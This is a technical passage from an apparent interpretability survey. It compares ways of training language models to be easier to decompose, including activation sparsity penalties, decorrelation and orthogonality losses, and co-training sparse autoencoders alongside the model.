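Many researchers fit SAEs to the residual stream, which a feed-forward penalty doesn't act on directly. Ten of Cetin's sparse layers, with an average of 29 active neurons each, add about 290 neuron output vectors to the stream on a typical token, compared with about 9,000 in the unpenalised model. This makes the stream simpler, but it also holds the token's embedding and the outputs of ten attention layers. The penalty doesn't apply to these, so training could even move some computation into attention.

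The penalty also does not affect how much the output vectors overlap. Ten layers have 56,320 neurons in total, writing into a stream with 2,048 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap however many are active at once. Having fewer active at once should reduce how often overlapping directions interfere, which might help an SAE. The penalty could also help indirectly. When interference in the stream opens a gate by mistake, the resulting activation now adds to the loss, so training has a small incentive to keep the directions that gates read from well apart. Both effects are plausible, but both could be too weak to see in a dictionary.

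Takahashi and colleagues put a hard limit on the stream itself, gradually fading out all but the 64 largest values of the hidden state over the first 20% of training. Unlike a penalty, this makes the number of active units exact, leaves no λ to tune, and gives the model nothing to gain by shrinking its activations. But every token gets exactly 64 active units, whether it is part of a web address or the name of a chemical, while a penalised model can use more units where it needs them. In their largest model, the cross-entropy rose by about 0.22, five times the rise in Cetin's recommended model. The two models differ in both the rule and where it is applied, so this isn't a clean comparison of TopK with L1. In an eight-layer version, perplexity was 19.4 with the limit on every layer and 16.1 with the last two exempt, against 14.7 for the ordinary model, which suggests that the location matters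 a great deal. Each coordinate of the hidden state also became more specific. The entropy of a coordinate's activity over the vocabulary was around 6 to 7 throughout the limited layers, compared with roughly 8 to 9.5 in much of the ordinary model, and a coordinate that responded to "work" in layer 22 did the same in nearly all the other layers. Part of the fall in entropy is automatic, since a unit that is silent on most tokens has fewer tokens to spread over. Adding a constant to the "work" coordinate made the model write about machines and engines, which is better evidence, though it comes from a few hand-picked examples.

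### An experiment that would settle it

An experiment on dictionaries could reuse most of Cetin's recipe at its smallest size, 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens. It needs at least three kinds of model: a SiLU model, a ReLU model without a penalty, and a ReLU model with a penalty and its dead neurons revived. The ReLU model without a penalty is needed to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of switching from SiLU to ReLU.

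Each model then needs new dictionaries in two places, a transcoder across the feed-forward block and an SAE on the residual stream. The transcoder should gain more, for the reason given above. But it also has a stronger baseline, because a block with 29 active neurons out of 5,632 is already a sparse dictionary that reproduces its own output perfectly. A transcoder with the same L0 can't be sparser or more accurate than the block, so it is only useful if its latents are easier to understand than the neurons, for example because it splits a neuron with five meanings into five latents. The Sparse Transformer work by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that neurons can be the better choice when a layer is this sparse, though their model used a hard limit on the number of active neurons and was trained on simple stories.

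## Penalising correlation and overlap between neurons

An L1 penalty limits how much neurons fire, whatever they represent, but does not penalise overlap between their output directions. A decorrelation loss penalises neurons that tend to fire on the same tokens, and an orthogonality loss penalises neurons that write in similar directions. Neither loss necessarily gives a neuron a single meaning, though both look like direct ways to reduce superposition.

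### The two losses

To compute a decorrelation loss, take each neuron's activations over a batch of tokens, subtract their mean and divide by their standard deviation. The correlation Cᵢⱼ between neurons i and j is then the average product of their normalized activations, and the loss is

L_dec = Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ²

Suppose neuron 1 has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four tokens, and neuron 2 has 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their correlation is 0.58, so the 2-by-2 matrix C has ones on its diagonal and 0.58 off it. The loss is 2 × 0.58² ≈ 0.67. If neuron 2 fired on the first and third tokens instead, the correlation and the loss would both be zero.

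An orthogonality loss uses the weights and needs no data. If column i of W is the direction that neuron i writes, then entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of two neurons' directions, and the loss is

L_orth = Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

If W has columns w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are both 0.6, and the loss, which is the sum of their squares, is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Rotating w₂ to (0, 1) reduces the loss to zero. Halving both vectors also reduces the loss, to 0.045, without changing the angle between them, so the columns need a fixed length.

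This loss can't reach zero when a layer has more neurons than the space they write into has dimensions. As in the toy models, the mean squared dot product between N unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (N − m)/(m(N − 1)), while random unit vectors average 1/m. A feed-forward layer commonly has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which makes the minimum about three quarters of the random value. Random directions therefore already have low overlap, and a penalty mostly corrects directions that training has made more alike than chance would.

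The orthogonality loss also penalises every overlap equally. A neuron for French and a neuron for Python code rarely fire together, so an overlap between them does little harm, but it is penalised as much as the same overlap between two neurons that constantly fire together. Weighting each squared dot product by how often both neurons fire together would fit the problem better. None of the experiments described below used this weighting.

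### Why uncorrelated neurons can still mix features

If two independent features have strengths a and b with equal variance v, a neuron that carries a and another that carries b are uncorrelated and monosemantic. After a 45-degree rotation, the neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Their covariance is (v − v)/2 = 0, so they are still uncorrelated, but each responds to both features. More generally, if any number of neurons have covariance matrix vI, where I is the identity matrix, a rotation R leaves it unchanged because R(vI)Rᵀ = vI. The decorrelation loss is therefore zero before and after the rotation.

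The loss favours separating the features when their variances are unequal, but only weakly, because the network can rescale them. With variances of 4 and 1, the rotated neurons have a correlation of 0.6. If the network halves a before mixing it with b, the loss is zero again, and a later layer can undo the halving.

Researchers know this problem from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar feature vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) proves that if a loss depends only on the similarity between the vectors of different inputs, any rotation of a best solution is also a best solution. *CCAR* (2026) restates the result and notes that it also holds for contrastive learning with labels.

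A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so it can't represent a − b. The rotation argument therefore doesn't apply to it directly, but a simpler argument does. Suppose neuron 1 fires on French text and on open brackets, and neuron 2 fires on chemistry and on recipes. If the four features are independent, the two neurons are exactly uncorrelated, even though both are polysemantic. The loss discourages sharing a feature between neurons much more than it discourages packing several features into one neuron.

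Decorrelation can even make monosemantic neurons worse. Suppose 1% of tokens are about dogs, and a tenth of those are about poodles. If one neuron fires on exactly the dog tokens and another on exactly the poodle tokens, their correlation is 0.31. If the dog neuron stops firing on poodles, the correlation falls to −0.003. The loss therefore rewards feature absorption in the model's own neurons.

The loss will probably also reduce how much variance an SAE explains at a given L0. Neurons that are uncorrelated and have equal variance spread the layer's variance evenly over all its dimensions, which gives the highest possible effective dimension. If the features are as easy to find as before, explained variance alone would make the regularizer look worse than it is.

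### A small test in a language model

*Training for Interpretability*, a self-published essay, directly tests a penalty on the correlation between neurons' activations, which it calls an orthogonality penalty. It compares this penalty with three alternatives by training transformers of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories. The polysemanticity score is the entropy of a neuron's activity over categories of context, so lower is better. The table gives one setting of each method.

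| Method | Polysemanticity score | Perplexity (19.8 without a penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation, λ = 0.01 | about 15% higher | about 1.5 higher |
| Penalty on the entropy itself, λ = 0.001 | about 20% lower | about 0.5 higher |
| L1 on activations, λ = 0.001 | about 5% lower | 3 higher |
| Only the top 10% of neurons stay active | about 30% lower | about 0.7 higher |

The decorrelation loss reduced correlation between neurons by about 40%, yet the neurons became less specific. This agrees with the argument above, but the experiment is too weak to add much to it. The author trained one model per setting, so a 15% change could be noise. In a manual check of 20 neurons per model, five were clearly monosemantic in the plain model and four in the decorrelated one. The author also judged the entropy penalty by the same quantity it minimizes. The models seem undertrained, with a perplexity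 of 19.8. The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues had a loss of 1.466 on the same stories, which is a perplexity of about 4.3, and a different tokenizer is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The author also fitted SAEs to the frozen models, but gives few results. The models with a hard limit on active neurons needed fewer latents but had a worse reconstruction error, and without full curves of error against latents we can't tell which effect was larger. The models with the entropy penalty needed only modestly fewer latents. The essay gives no SAE results for the decorrelated models, so it doesn't show whether decorrelating neurons improves a dictionary.

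### Decorrelation during preference training

The best-known decorrelation experiment on a language model came out of a dispute over whether monosemantic neurons hurt performance. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) linked the success of larger models to their having fewer monosemantic neurons, and proposed inhibiting these neurons while fine-tuning models of up to 88 million parameters. In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested this link with a score computed from each neuron's input weights and bias. In the GPT-2 family, the two larger models scored as more monosemantic than the medium one, and the Pythia models showed no clear order, so they concluded that size and monosemanticity have no clear relation.

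They then looked at training within one model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In all three GPT-2 models, the score rose after DPO. Yan and colleagues took this as a reason to encourage monosemanticity, and added a decorrelation loss to DPO:

L = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

with a weight of 0.0001, in a single transformer block. Here z holds the values W_u x of the gated feed-forward block, before the gate multiplies them. The loss therefore acts on u and not on the neurons h that write into the residual stream.

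The rows of z in the formula could be either neurons or inputs. The paper's main measure of decorrelation, one minus the cosine similarity between the activations of different inputs, suggests they are inputs. In both cases, rotating the neurons leaves the loss unchanged. If the rows are inputs, a rotation R gives zRRᵀzᵀ = zzᵀ. If they are neurons, it gives ‖R(zzᵀ − I)Rᵀ‖ = ‖zzᵀ − I‖. So the loss does not push the network towards one neuron per feature rather than a mixture.

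The evidence that neurons became more monosemantic is thin. The GPT-2 score needs a bias term, which Llama models lack, so Yan and colleagues relied on the distance between inputs and the variance across neurons, using the variance as a proxy for sparsity. It rose in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, but variance is a poor measure of sparsity. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same sum of squares, but the first has the higher variance (1 versus 0.75) even though all four of its neurons are active and the second has only one active. Yan and colleagues also mapped the most prominent neurons to vocabulary and found sensible groups in the last layer, such as "killed", "destroyed" and "attacked". They gave no such lists for plain DPO, and they did not fit a dictionary.

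The effect on the task was clearer. In three tests, GPT-3.5 judged whether outputs continued a toxic prompt harmlessly, reframed a negative thought, or avoided flattering the user's opinions. The table shows the share of outputs that passed each test for plain DPO and for DPO with the decorrelation loss.

| Model | Toxicity | Reframing | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
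| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

All nine scores went up, which is unlikely to be chance, although individual differences are noisy. Every toxicity score is a whole percentage, which suggests about 100 prompts, so the standard error of a difference would be about 7 points. An L1 penalty beat plain DPO in five of the nine cases and beat the decorrelation loss in one, toxicity on Llama 3, although Yan and colleagues describe it as inferior throughout. Results also depended heavily on the block. The best block was in the middle of the network for toxicity and near the start for reframing, so if Yan and colleagues picked the block by its test score, the gains are somewhat inflated.

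Yan and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helped by reducing overfitting, a plausible explanation that has little to do with monosemantic neurons. DPO overfits on a small dataset because it can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers without limit, and the extra loss slowed this down. Many regularizers might do the same.

### What followed

This 2024 experiment used models that are now old, and later work has taken several directions. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) continued work on the opposite approach, inhibiting monosemantic neurons while pretraining models about 30 times larger than the earlier ones. *MonoLoss* (2026) directly rewarded each unit for responding to similar images, instead of using correlation as a proxy. Adding this loss while fine-tuning two image classifiers raised accuracy on the standard ImageNet test by up to 0.6%.

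In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) applied the orthogonality loss to dictionary directions instead of neurons. They took a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and continued training it on mathematics problems with a penalty on the dot products between its dictionary directions. They then froze the dictionary, left the SAE in the model and adapted the model around it with low-rank updates. The dictionary has about two billion pairs of directions, so each step penalised only the pairs among 1,024 random latents, and any given pair came up about once in 4,100 steps.

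Miller and colleagues wanted to edit one latent without interfering with the others. They bound the output error from such interference by a quantity that grows with the dictionary's mean squared overlap. To test such edits, they found 12 latents for men's first names and 30 word problems about men. Whenever the latent for one name fired, they switched it off and added the direction of another, which gave 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not change significantly.

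Spillover was slightly higher with the two weaker penalties than with none, as measured by the share of the original answer's words that survive the swap in order (a higher share means less spillover). The share was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 at the two weaker settings, and 0.773 at the strongest. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of examples, and each setting had only one SAE, so the small gain at the strongest setting could come from training noise. The test is also easy, because changing a name leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

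Lower overlap made the latents easier to edit separately, but automated interpretability scores stayed constant across all the penalties. This is expected, because the loss has no term for meaning. Random directions would overlap nearly as little. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, their mean squared overlap is within 4% of the minimum for a dictionary of this size.

### When non-negative features help accuracy

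Requiring features to be non-negative breaks the rotation symmetry, because a rotation generally turns some non-negative values negative. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* uses this by putting a ReLU on the network's output features. The features become sparse, and each tends to respond to one class of image.

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such features also make classifiers more robust. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image network, without labels on ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of images. One copy used ordinary contrastive learning and the other used the non-negative version. They also fitted an SAE to the ordinary network. They then switched a fraction of the training labels to random wrong classes and trained a linear classifier on each set of frozen features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

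| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| 90% | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |

Even with 90% wrong labels, the right class is still the most common label for its images, so a network can learn from them. The 13.7-point gain at that level is large, but it depends on the noise. With clean labels the non-negative features were no better, and on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, they were 1.7 points worse. The method isn't a decorrelation loss, so the result supports constraints that break the rotation symmetry but is weak evidence about the losses defined above.

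Fine-tuning the whole network on few examples showed a similar pattern. With 10% of the data, the non-negative version gained 3.9 points, with lower training accuracy but higher validation accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added ReLUs to the low-rank updates used to fine-tune a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. On a sentiment task, this raised accuracy from 92.8% to 94.8% compared with ordinary low-rank updates, and lowered an average harm score from 7.90 to 3.53. On a set of general instructions, the harm score barely changed, from 6.12 to 6.04. Zhang and colleagues measured how sparse the updates were but not whether any neuron had a single meaning.

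Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They represent two features in one dimension and measure how well that single number separates inputs where x₁ is larger from those where x₂ is larger. The polysemantic choice is x₁ − x₂ and the monosemantic one is x₁. They score each by the gap between the class means divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and prove that x₁ scores higher once at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. But the score depends on units, since halving a feature doubles its score. Dividing by the square root of the product fixes this, and x₁ − x₂ then scores higher at every noise rate, for example 0.88 against 0.65 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The few-shot results suggest a simpler explanation, that sparse, non-negative features leave a classifier less room to memorize wrong or unrepresentative examples.

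## Training sparse autoencoders together with the model

The penalties covered so far act on properties that researchers expect to help a later decomposition, such as few active neurons or little overlap between their directions. Co-training instead trains the SAEs alongside the language model and adds their errors to the model's own loss. Lai and Heimersheim tested this on a very small model in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*.

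### One training step

Lai and Heimersheim attach an SAE to the residual stream before the first transformer block and after every block. Training then repeats four steps.

1. Run a batch of text through the model and keep the activation vector x at each of these positions.
2. Encode each x into latents f with its SAE, and decode them into a reconstruction x̂. The next block of the model still receives x, not x̂.
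3. Add the SAE losses, averaged over layers, to the prediction loss:

   loss = prediction loss + mean over layers of [λ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖ + α Σ fᵢ]

4. Send the gradient of this sum back through the SAEs and the model, and update the weights of both.

The coefficients λ and α can differ between layers. After training, the experimenter discards the SAEs, freezes the model and fits new dictionaries to it at several levels of sparsity.

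Passing x̂ to the next block in step 2 would be a mistake, for reasons that *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes. That project trained two SAEs at once, one on each side of a feed-forward layer in a frozen model. When the layer received the first SAE's reconstructions, the second SAE's training data changed whenever the first SAE changed. Early in training, the first SAE could not reconstruct anything, so the second had no meaningful data. Giving the layer the true activations solved both problems.

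Each SAE's loss reaches every model weight that comes before that SAE, because x depends on all of them. In a model with four blocks and five SAEs, the gradients go to these places:

| Weights | Prediction loss | SAE losses |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | yes | all five |
| Block 1 | yes | the four SAEs after blocks 1 to 4 |
| Block 4 | yes | the SAE after block 4 |
| Output layer | yes | none, unless it shares its matrix with the embeddings |
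| Each SAE | no | its own |

Block 1 receives gradients from four SAEs and block 4 from only one, so equal coefficients don't regularize the blocks equally.

For example, suppose an activation is x = (1, 0.2) and the SAE has two latents that each read one coordinate. If both latents are active, the gradient of the L1 term shrinks both coordinates at the same rate, so when the weak feature reaches zero, the strong one has only fallen to 0.8. If the SAE leaves out the weak feature, it reconstructs (1, 0) with a squared error of 0.04, and the gradient of that error shrinks the second coordinate. In both cases, the weak feature disappears unless it helps prediction enough.

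The SAE losses don't necessarily push features apart. In the earlier example of opposed features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE needs only one latent at 0.2. If the same features had perpendicular directions, the latents would sum to 1.8. The L1 term is therefore lower when the features cancel, and only the prediction loss opposes this arrangement. An L1 penalty favoured sharing in the two-feature toy model for the same reason.

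### Why a fresh dictionary

A commenter on the post asked why Lai and Heimersheim discarded the co-trained SAEs, and suggested that those SAEs might look more interpretable than they are. Lai replied that the SAEs were "actually quite good" and that he was using them in other experiments. He discarded them here because he wanted to show that the model's weights had changed, and a good score from an SAE trained with the model would not show that.

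There is also the practical reason that a co-trained SAE has only the sparsity level it was trained at, whereas fresh dictionaries can be trained at a range of levels.

### Stopping the gradient

Automatic differentiation software can block the gradient at any point. If it is blocked between x and the SAE, the SAE losses update only the SAEs. The model then trains on the prediction loss alone and, with the same seed and data order, ends up identical to a model trained without SAEs. For comparisons that use freshly trained dictionaries, Lai and Heimersheim's plain baseline is therefore equivalent to the stop-gradient version.

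The stop-gradient run is still useful for judging co-trained SAEs. Its SAEs also trained on a changing model but had no influence on it, so comparing the two sets isolates the gradient's effect. That effect combines a real change in the model with co-adaptation, and the fresh dictionaries help separate the two.

One can choose a setting between stop-gradient (β = 0) and full co-training (β = 1) by multiplying the gradient from the SAEs by β where it enters the model. The SAEs still receive x unchanged in the forward pass. Their own gradients are not scaled, so they learn at full speed even when β is small.

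Pulling x towards its reconstruction x̂ as if x̂ were a fixed target goes wrong with an L1 SAE, because the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate each feature. Suppose that x̂ is always 0.05 below x in a one-dimensional example. The squared error is then 0.0025 whatever the value of x, so the true gradient with respect to x is zero. Treating x̂ as fixed instead gives a gradient of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which pushes x down. The next reconstruction falls too, so training keeps pushing x down.

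No published experiment appears to have compared these variants using a language model. The closest test, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is inside a single SAE. The paper trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the loss of a larger dictionary normally also sends gradients into the smaller ones. Blocking those gradients improved feature absorption when few latents were active, but worsened loss recovered, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. The spurious correlation removal test later did badly in Chanin's audit, so the result is a little less negative than it looks. Either way, it is weak evidence about language models.

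### The Shakespeare experiment

Lai and Heimersheim trained a GPT-2-style model with four blocks and a 64-dimensional residual stream on the works of Shakespeare, using one character per token. They trained five SAEs alongside it, using the losses from Bricken and colleagues and a target L0 of about 10. The plain and regularized models trained for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. They trained ten independent pairs of models and SAEs.

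Ten pairs is an unusually large sample for this subject. With ten models on each side, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations to be significant in an ordinary t-test. With two on each side, it must be about 4.3.

On most layers, newly trained dictionaries reliably had a smaller cross-entropy increase at the same L0 when they decomposed a regularized model. On layer 3, the regularized model usually did better but sometimes did worse. According to the post's summary, all layers improved, which is true on average but not for every pair. Lai and Heimersheim plot the gains but don't give numbers, so the gains are hard to compare with those from other methods.

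Their main comparison uses an L0 of around 50, which is hardly sparse in a 64-dimensional stream because any 50 perpendicular directions cover all but 14 dimensions. At that L0, the curves depend mostly on how well the dictionary captures the last few dimensions, and less on whether it found features. The low-L0 end of the curves, near the target of 10, is much better evidence.

The regularized models also reached a slightly lower prediction loss than the plain ones, so their smaller cross-entropy increase can't come from a weaker starting model. If both the starting loss and the increase are lower, the regularized model also predicts better in absolute terms with an SAE inserted.

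The dataset is small and the model passed over it several times, so Lai and Heimersheim suspect that the SAE losses lowered the prediction loss by reducing overfitting, as many regularizers do. A plain model that has begun to memorize its text may also be harder to decompose, in which case dropout or earlier stopping might improve the dictionaries too. The experiments lack a control for this, a plain model trained with its best dropout rate or stopping time. Large language models are trained on most of their text about once, so a penalty is less likely to lower their prediction loss and more likely to raise it.

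Lai and Heimersheim also tested all the layers together by replacing the residual stream at every position with its reconstruction in the same forward pass. They plotted the loss increase against the total number of active latents over all layers. This is harder than replacing one layer at a time because errors can build up. The error at the embeddings changes what block 1 computes, so the next SAE receives an activation unlike those it trained on. The regularized models did better on this test as well. This is the most relevant result in the post for tracing a circuit through the whole model, because such a circuit depends on every layer's dictionary.

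They chose large coefficients to make the effect easy to see, and did not tune the learning rate or training time. Coefficients that are too large harm prediction, and they expect there is an optimal range but did not look for it.

### Activation shrinkage

GPT-2 can shrink its residual stream with almost no effect on its predictions, because every block reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If training multiplies the embeddings and every block's output by a positive number c, the LayerNorms cancel the change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Any SAE loss that decreases as c decreases therefore pushes the model to shrink the stream, and the prediction loss does not counteract this.

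Lai and Heimersheim noticed this and divided the reconstruction error by the length of the activation, ‖x‖. To see how far this helps, suppose that an activation has length 10, the SAE's squared error is 4 and its latents sum to 12. If the activation shrinks and the SAE shrinks its latents to match, the possible loss terms change like this:

| Scale c | Squared error | Error ÷ ‖x‖ (published) | Sum of latents (published) | Error ÷ ‖x‖² | Sum of latents ÷ ‖x‖ |
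|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

The squared error scales with c², while the published error term and the sum of the latents both scale with c. The division therefore weakens the incentive to shrink but does not remove it. Because shrinking carries no penalty, the best value of c is still zero.

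Dividing by ‖x‖ does clearly help the SAEs. Both terms of the SAE loss then scale with c, so the balance between accuracy and sparsity stays the same as the stream shrinks. With the raw squared error, the SAEs would become sparser and less accurate during training just because the stream was shrinking.

The remaining shrinkage probably doesn't explain the published gain, since Lai and Heimersheim compare fresh dictionaries at equal L0. The shrinkage mainly weakens the regularizer. At c = 0.1, the SAE terms are a tenth as large as at c = 1, so two runs with the same λ and α can end up with quite different amounts of regularization.

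Dividing the squared error by ‖x‖² and the sum of the latents by ‖x‖ would stop the model from lowering the loss by shrinking its activations. Rescaling x to a fixed length before it enters the SAE does both. The gradient has to flow through the norm, because if the code treats ‖x‖ as a constant, the gradient of the squared error still pushes the activations down, even though shrinking them no longer lowers the loss. In the published version, treating the norm as a constant doubles the shrinking pressure from the error term.

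The model can also lower the published error term by adding the same number to every coordinate of the stream. The LayerNorms subtract this number, so the predictions don't change, and the SAE's biases absorb it, so the reconstruction error doesn't change either, but ‖x‖ grows. In the example above, adding 4 to each of the 64 coordinates raises the length from 10 to about 33.5 (if the coordinates averaged zero before) and lowers the published error term from 0.4 to 0.12. Applying a LayerNorm to x before the SAE prevents both this and the shrinking, because the SAE then receives the same input as the next block.

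The post reports no activation lengths, so it is unclear whether either of these happened in the Shakespeare models. Its formula also doesn't specify whether ‖x‖ is the length of each token's vector or an average, or whether gradients flow through it. Anyone who reuses the loss should check both points in Lai's published training script. Logging the average length of the stream at every layer would show any shrinkage directly.

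The dictionary directions still need a fixed length, because an SAE can otherwise lower its L1 loss by shrinking its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns about this. In co-training, this rescaling would remove the L1 pressure on the model too.

### Choosing the settings

**Number and width of the SAEs.** A standard GPT-2 block with d dimensions has about 12d² weights. An SAE with r times as many latents as dimensions has about 2rd², or r/6 times as many. At r = 16, an SAE after every block adds about 2.7 times the model's own weights to train. Lai said that co-training takes "quite a bit more" computation than ordinary training. *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* uses a model of the same shape as Lai's, trained on the same text, with latents in its third layer numbered up to at least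 621. Five SAEs of that width would have about 400,000 weights, compared with the model's 216,000 parameters. Adapting a finished model to its SAE takes far less computation, about ten million times less by an estimate in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*.

Using fewer SAEs saves computation but puts no pressure on the blocks after the last SAE. Another option is to keep all the SAEs but train with one chosen at random at each step, multiplying its gradient into the model by the number of SAEs so that the average pressure stays the same. This should work in principle, but the gradients would be noisier and each SAE would get less training.

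**Target sparsity.** Lai and Heimersheim regularized at an L0 of about 10 and found gains at 50, so the benefit does not seem confined to the training target. They tried only one target, and a model with a wider residual stream would need a different one. An L1 SAE reaches a target only if its sparsity coefficient α is tuned, and α has to change as the model changes. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), which trains an SAE to represent whole steps of a written argument, adjusts this coefficient automatically by comparing a running average of the sparsity with the target, and keeps it within fixed limits. The same controller could work for co-training, but it should adjust α rather than β, because adjusting β would change the pressure on the model every time the SAE missed its target.

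**Coefficients for each layer.** Activation lengths differ between layers, so the same loss coefficients have a stronger effect at some layers than at others. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, describes this inconsistency in ordinary SAEs and proposes a normalization that makes the size of the latents depend much less on the size of the activations. In co-training, normalizing x before the SAE fixes both this inconsistency and the shrinkage.

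**When to switch the term on.** An untrained SAE gives the model a poor training signal. If x̂ is still close to zero, the published error term is ‖x‖²/‖x‖ = ‖x‖, which only penalizes the length of the activation. It seems safer to stop the gradient to the model until the SAEs reconstruct well, then raise β gradually. The evidence from activation penalties is mixed. Lomeli and colleagues got more sparsity by starting the penalty late, while Cetin and colleagues avoided dead neurons with a late start but found that activity gradually rose again. Starting late also leaves the model less training time to reorganize.

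**Type of SAE.** Lai and Heimersheim used an L1 SAE, which is no longer the obvious choice. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported on Transformer Circuits in 2024 that TopK and Gated SAEs both performed significantly better than L1 SAEs, and about as well as each other. A Gated SAE decides whether a latent is active separately from how active it is. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) notes that the L1 loss often shrinks activations during SAE training because it keeps lowering the inputs to the latents. With a TopK SAE, the reconstruction error is the only SAE loss that reaches the model. If x is also normalized, this removes most of the problems in this section, though the model may adapt to the rule that every token uses the same number of latents.

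### How strong the baseline SAE should be

To be worthwhile, co-training has to beat better SAEs trained on the plain model, because those need far less computation. The small-model debugger used end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output as well as its activations, with JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold. These SAEs increased cross-entropy by less than 0.05 per layer at an L0 of about 10, and the post doesn't mention any regularization of the model. A good SAE may therefore leave little for co-training to improve on a model of this size.

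Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gets most of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. The SAE trains normally until the last 25 million tokens, when its loss also includes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Using the reconstruction then raised cross-entropy by 20–50% less, but results on SAEBench were mixed. Adding low-rank adapters to the model, or a linear adapter, gave similar improvements, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined. Karvonen suggests that the methods all correct the same easily fixed error.

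Co-training may correct that error too, so its gain may not add to theirs. Applying Karvonen's fine-tuning to the fresh dictionaries of both the plain and the regularized models would test this. If the difference between the models disappears, a few percent of extra SAE training can correct the same error as co-training with less compute.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no published follow-up seems to have co-trained SAEs or transcoders with a larger language model. Lai and Heimersheim proposed trying GPT-2 small next, probably by fine-tuning it. They doubted that the technique would become popular except for models built to be as interpretable as possible. Several projects have since combined parts of the idea with something else.

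*MetaSAEs* (2026) trains two SAEs together while the language model stays frozen. A penalty discourages the first SAE from learning latents that the second can split into simpler ones. With an L0 of 64 in both conditions, latents from joint training fired together less often and scored higher on automated interpretability, but squared reconstruction error was 9.3% higher. In a control with the penalty set to zero, joint training gave no systematic reduction in latents firing together, so the gain came from the penalty rather than from joint training alone. Co-training with a language model needs the same control, which is the stop-gradient run.

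*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the closest large-scale work to this approach. Its model, Steerling-8B, trained under interpretability constraints throughout, first on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. This shows that a model with 8 billion parameters can train under interpretability losses and stay useful. But the performance gap does not isolate the effect of the interpretability constraints, because Steerling also has a concept module, generates text differently from a standard transformer, and differs from the comparison models in data and training time. Isolating that effect would require comparing Steerling with a standard model trained on the same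 data with the same amount of computation.

Training image models for sparsity and their task together has worked better than its reputation suggested. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and earlier SAEs fitted to finished CLIP models mostly found features that respond only to images or only to text. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes the model's representation sparse during training, and reports features that respond to both images and text and competitive performance on downstream tasks. Because it uses no separate SAE, this method is closer to the TopK language models of Takahashi and colleagues than to co-training.

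A natural next step would be to co-train a transcoder T with a feed-forward layer F. The loss would include ‖F(x) − T(x)‖², divided by the variance of F(x) so that shrinking the output doesn't help. This would push F towards a computation that a sparse network can imitate, whereas a residual-stream SAE only shapes the vectors between computations. Korznikov and colleagues report that in the Sparse Transformer, where the right answer is known, the transcoder's normalized error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and the directions it found were closer to the true ones. That layer was sparse by design, though, so an ordinary layer may be much harder to imitate. The model could also make F easier to imitate by moving computation into the attention layers. To check whether F still does as much, one could measure how much the prediction loss rises when F's output is set to zero, in both the plain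 and the co-trained model.

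## Fine-tuning a finished model to fit its dictionary

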